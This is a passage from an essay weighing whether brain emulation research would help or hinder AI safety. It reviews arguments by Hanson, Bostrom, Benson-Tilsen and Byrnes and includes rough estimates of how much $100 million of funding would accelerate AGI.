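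Salamon also warned that copies of one uploaded person might gain power by outcompeting everyone else or by hacking, and that editing an upload to make it smarter could soon make it inhuman.

### Hanson's economy of uploads

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes a world in which renting an upload costs less than hiring a person. Employers can copy a good worker as often as they like, so the number of uploads grows rapidly and they take over almost all paid work. Hanson estimates uploads might typically think about 1,000 times faster than people, and some a million times faster.

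If one person's upload does a job slightly better than another's, competing employers make thousands of copies of the first and few or none of the second. They also prefer training and mental adjustments that raise output. As Eth summarises the book, most uploads would be smarter, more patient, more focused on work and less prone to mistakes than most people today. Hanson sees weaker evidence that they would also be more law-abiding and better at coordinating.

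These traits would be useful for building a safe AGI, but they undermine another part of Eth's case. Eth expects people to choose unusually ethical candidates for uploading, at least while the technology is new and the public is arguing about it. In Hanson's economy, profit would probably influence who gets copied much more than ethics would. Fierce competition might also lead companies to neglect safety when developing de novo AI.

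Hanson's scenario requires uploads to become cheap well before other AGI exists. Renting 20,000 H100s currently costs $40,000 an hour. If an upload running on them works at one to five times human speed, each hour's worth of human work costs $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times the $200 a senior professional charges. If the price of computing halved every two years, uploads would match the professional's rate in 11 to 15 years. They could be affordable by the time Schons expects the first one, but de novo AI would have become cheaper too.

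### Bostrom's two transitions

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that humanity would still face the dangerous transition to de novo AGI after developing emulation. The brain's design limits how far anyone can improve an emulation, so de novo AGI would eventually be more powerful, and somebody would build it. Developing emulation first would therefore expose people to the risks of both transitions, whereas de novo AGI, if it came first and went well, could help manage the arrival of emulation.

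The argument depends on how much uploads would reduce the second risk. Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to de novo AGI carries a 20 percent chance of disaster and introducing uploads carries a 5 percent chance. Emulation first is then safer only if uploads cut the risk of the later transition from 20 percent to below about 16 percent. Eth thinks a team of fast, careful and ethical uploads could do that. He adds that if such a team can't build a safe AGI, ordinary people are even less likely to.

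Bostrom also warned that work on emulation might lead to brain-inspired AI first, which he considers the most dangerous of the three. Eth accepts this, and supports speeding up emulation only if doing so does not make brain-inspired AI more likely to come first. Salamon had the same concern, because better hardware, imaging and computational neuroscience, the three main inputs to emulation, would all help brain-inspired AI too.

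### The danger of partial emulations

In *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen develops this worry into a general argument against emulation research. He thinks a true human emulation would be very valuable and worth its risks, but that partial brain emulations cause the harm. He defines these broadly as models of anything that makes human brains powerful, along with the tools for making such models, so even an accurate long-term model of one neuron could count.

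Some features of the brain are much easier to measure than others, so researchers will be able to copy a few long before they can copy them all. AI developers can use those few immediately and train an ordinary network to do the rest. If emulation researchers also use trained networks for the parts they can't copy, each substitution makes the result less human and its values less trustworthy. Benson-Tilsen concludes that solving anywhere between 5 and 95 percent of the emulation problem would be quite bad, and that a project that makes progress will most likely end up in that range.

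Benson-Tilsen considers several ways around this. A secret project could keep its partial results from AI companies, but he doubts that a project lasting many years could avoid leaks. Researchers could copy brains without trying to understand them, but a method that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex, which somebody else could enlarge and train. They could also leave out the slow processes behind learning. The result might behave like a person for 30 seconds, but Benson-Tilsen thinks it would be about as useful as existing language models.

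One commenter replied that AI companies are improving their systems quickly anyway, so anything they could take from emulation research would hardly matter. Benson-Tilsen answered that the plan makes sense only if an upload could do something important that AI can't. A successful project would eventually put that ability into a computer, and AI companies could then copy it. This is a good answer to people who want uploads for their abilities, but it is less convincing against those who mainly want them for their values.

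Steven Byrnes, who made the case for brain-inspired AI, agrees with Benson-Tilsen about projects that aim at a human emulation, but defends mapping the brain's connections. Byrnes thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, and that discovering it would be dangerous. But he expects a map of the connections, called a connectome, to add little to the thousands of studies that have already examined the cortex's circuits. A connectome is a snapshot, so it might show what an animal knows but not how the animal learns something new.

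Byrnes expects a connectome to reveal much more about what he calls the Steering Subsystem, the parts of the brain that produce innate drives such as compassion and the need for company. These parts contain a few thousand groups of neurons, and laboratories carefully describe about ten a year, so at that rate the work would take centuries. A connectome could show which groups to study first. Knowing how people come to care about each other might then help designers build an AGI that cares about people. AI companies have little need for this knowledge, so Byrnes doubts that anyone will acquire it in time without deliberate support.

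Benson-Tilsen replied that a whole-brain map would include the cortex, and that funders have a poor record of telling safe research from dangerous research. Benson-Tilsen also thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away and hopes for a long pause, so even a small acceleration seems too harmful to accept. Byrnes thinks AGI will probably come sooner and doubts that anyone can stop basic research, so he is willing to accept a small risk of speeding up AGI for the sake of progress on alignment.

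### How much $100 million would speed up AI

The memo includes an estimate of the harm, made with help from Anthropic's model Claude. The estimate multiplies the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience by the ratio of the investment to one year's spending on relevant neuroscience.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of yearly spending | 5% | 7% | 10% |
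| Product | 0.05% | 0.21% | 1% |
| Days by which AGI arrives sooner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |

The last row is the product multiplied by 365 days. The number of years until AGI does not affect the answer, because two effects cancel out. With a longer wait, neuroscience can contribute to more AI progress, but $100 million is a smaller part of total spending.

The 3 percent estimate is based mostly on a judgment about history. By the memo's count, neuroscience strongly influenced only two of 20 major advances in deep learning, the neural network itself and the convolutional network, and weakly influenced five more. The estimate also allows for a rare breakthrough. If each decade brought a 20 percent chance of a discovery about the brain that advanced AI by five years, the average gain would be one year per decade, the 10 percent in the last column.

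Benson-Tilsen would not accept history as a guide. He agrees that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far, but thinks this is because neuroscience has not yet made much progress. The calculation also treats money for emulation like any other neuroscience funding, although emulation researchers are trying to reproduce how the brain works. But even if their work were ten times as useful to AI developers as average neuroscience research, the central estimate would be only about eight days.

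The estimate therefore strongly supports the claim that spending $100 million would do little harm, but it does not refute the partial emulation argument. Benson-Tilsen is most concerned about a project that comes close to success. Such a project would probably cost tens of billions of dollars and would involve far more knowledge of the brain than anyone has now.

### With de novo AI far ahead

In 2026, AI systems proved famous theorems, but nobody had yet emulated a worm. Emulation is now very unlikely to come first unless governments stop AI development for decades. Hanson's economy of uploads is equally unlikely, because it depends on emulation arriving long before de novo AGI. Bostrom argued for letting de novo AGI come first, but there is no longer much of a decision to make about the order.

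Uploads that arrived soon after AGI would also be very scarce. The memo uses a forecast that the world's AI chips would equal 40 million H100s by the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later. If all of those chips ran emulations, they could support 2,000 uploads in 2026 and 5,000 in 2027. One percent of them could support 20 and then 50. The processors needed for one upload could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. A few very expensive uploads could do little to supervise AI on that scale, and ordinary people with good software could probably do more for less money.

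Speed would still matter mainly if a worldwide pause in AI development began after AGI existed and might collapse before uploads were ready. According to djbinder, $100 million spent now would bring uploads forward by about nine days. There is perhaps a 0.3 percent chance that those days would decide whether uploads were ready before the pause ended. In the same memo, djbinder estimates a 10 percent chance that uploads are useful and, if they are, a 10 percent chance of a pause. If having uploads in time then cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, the spending would reduce the overall risk by 0.3% × 10% × 10% × 10%, or three in a million. The inputs are guesses, but several of them would have to be much too low for the investment to look important.

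Benson-Tilsen's argument is also strongest during a pause. If there is no pause, AI companies can keep improving their systems without help from neuroscience. During a pause, emulation laboratories could continue to study how the brain learns, and their results might let somebody build a more powerful AI without a large data centre. Brains learn continually from little data, which the AI systems of 2026 do poorly, so the plasticity rules that an emulation needs may be the most useful thing about the brain for AI developers to know.

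Byrnes's case for connectomics depends on alignment researchers getting a brain map early enough to use it, but not on emulation arriving before AGI. He hopes for a basic human connectome by about 2040, or 2050 if funding is less generous. That may be too late if AGI comes within ten years, although a mouse connectome could be ready sooner.

Schons began studying emulation mainly as a way to limit the risks of advanced AI. AI is developing so fast that he has become less certain emulation will help. He now puts more weight on its scientific uses, such as testing ideas about mental illness on a model before trying them on animals.
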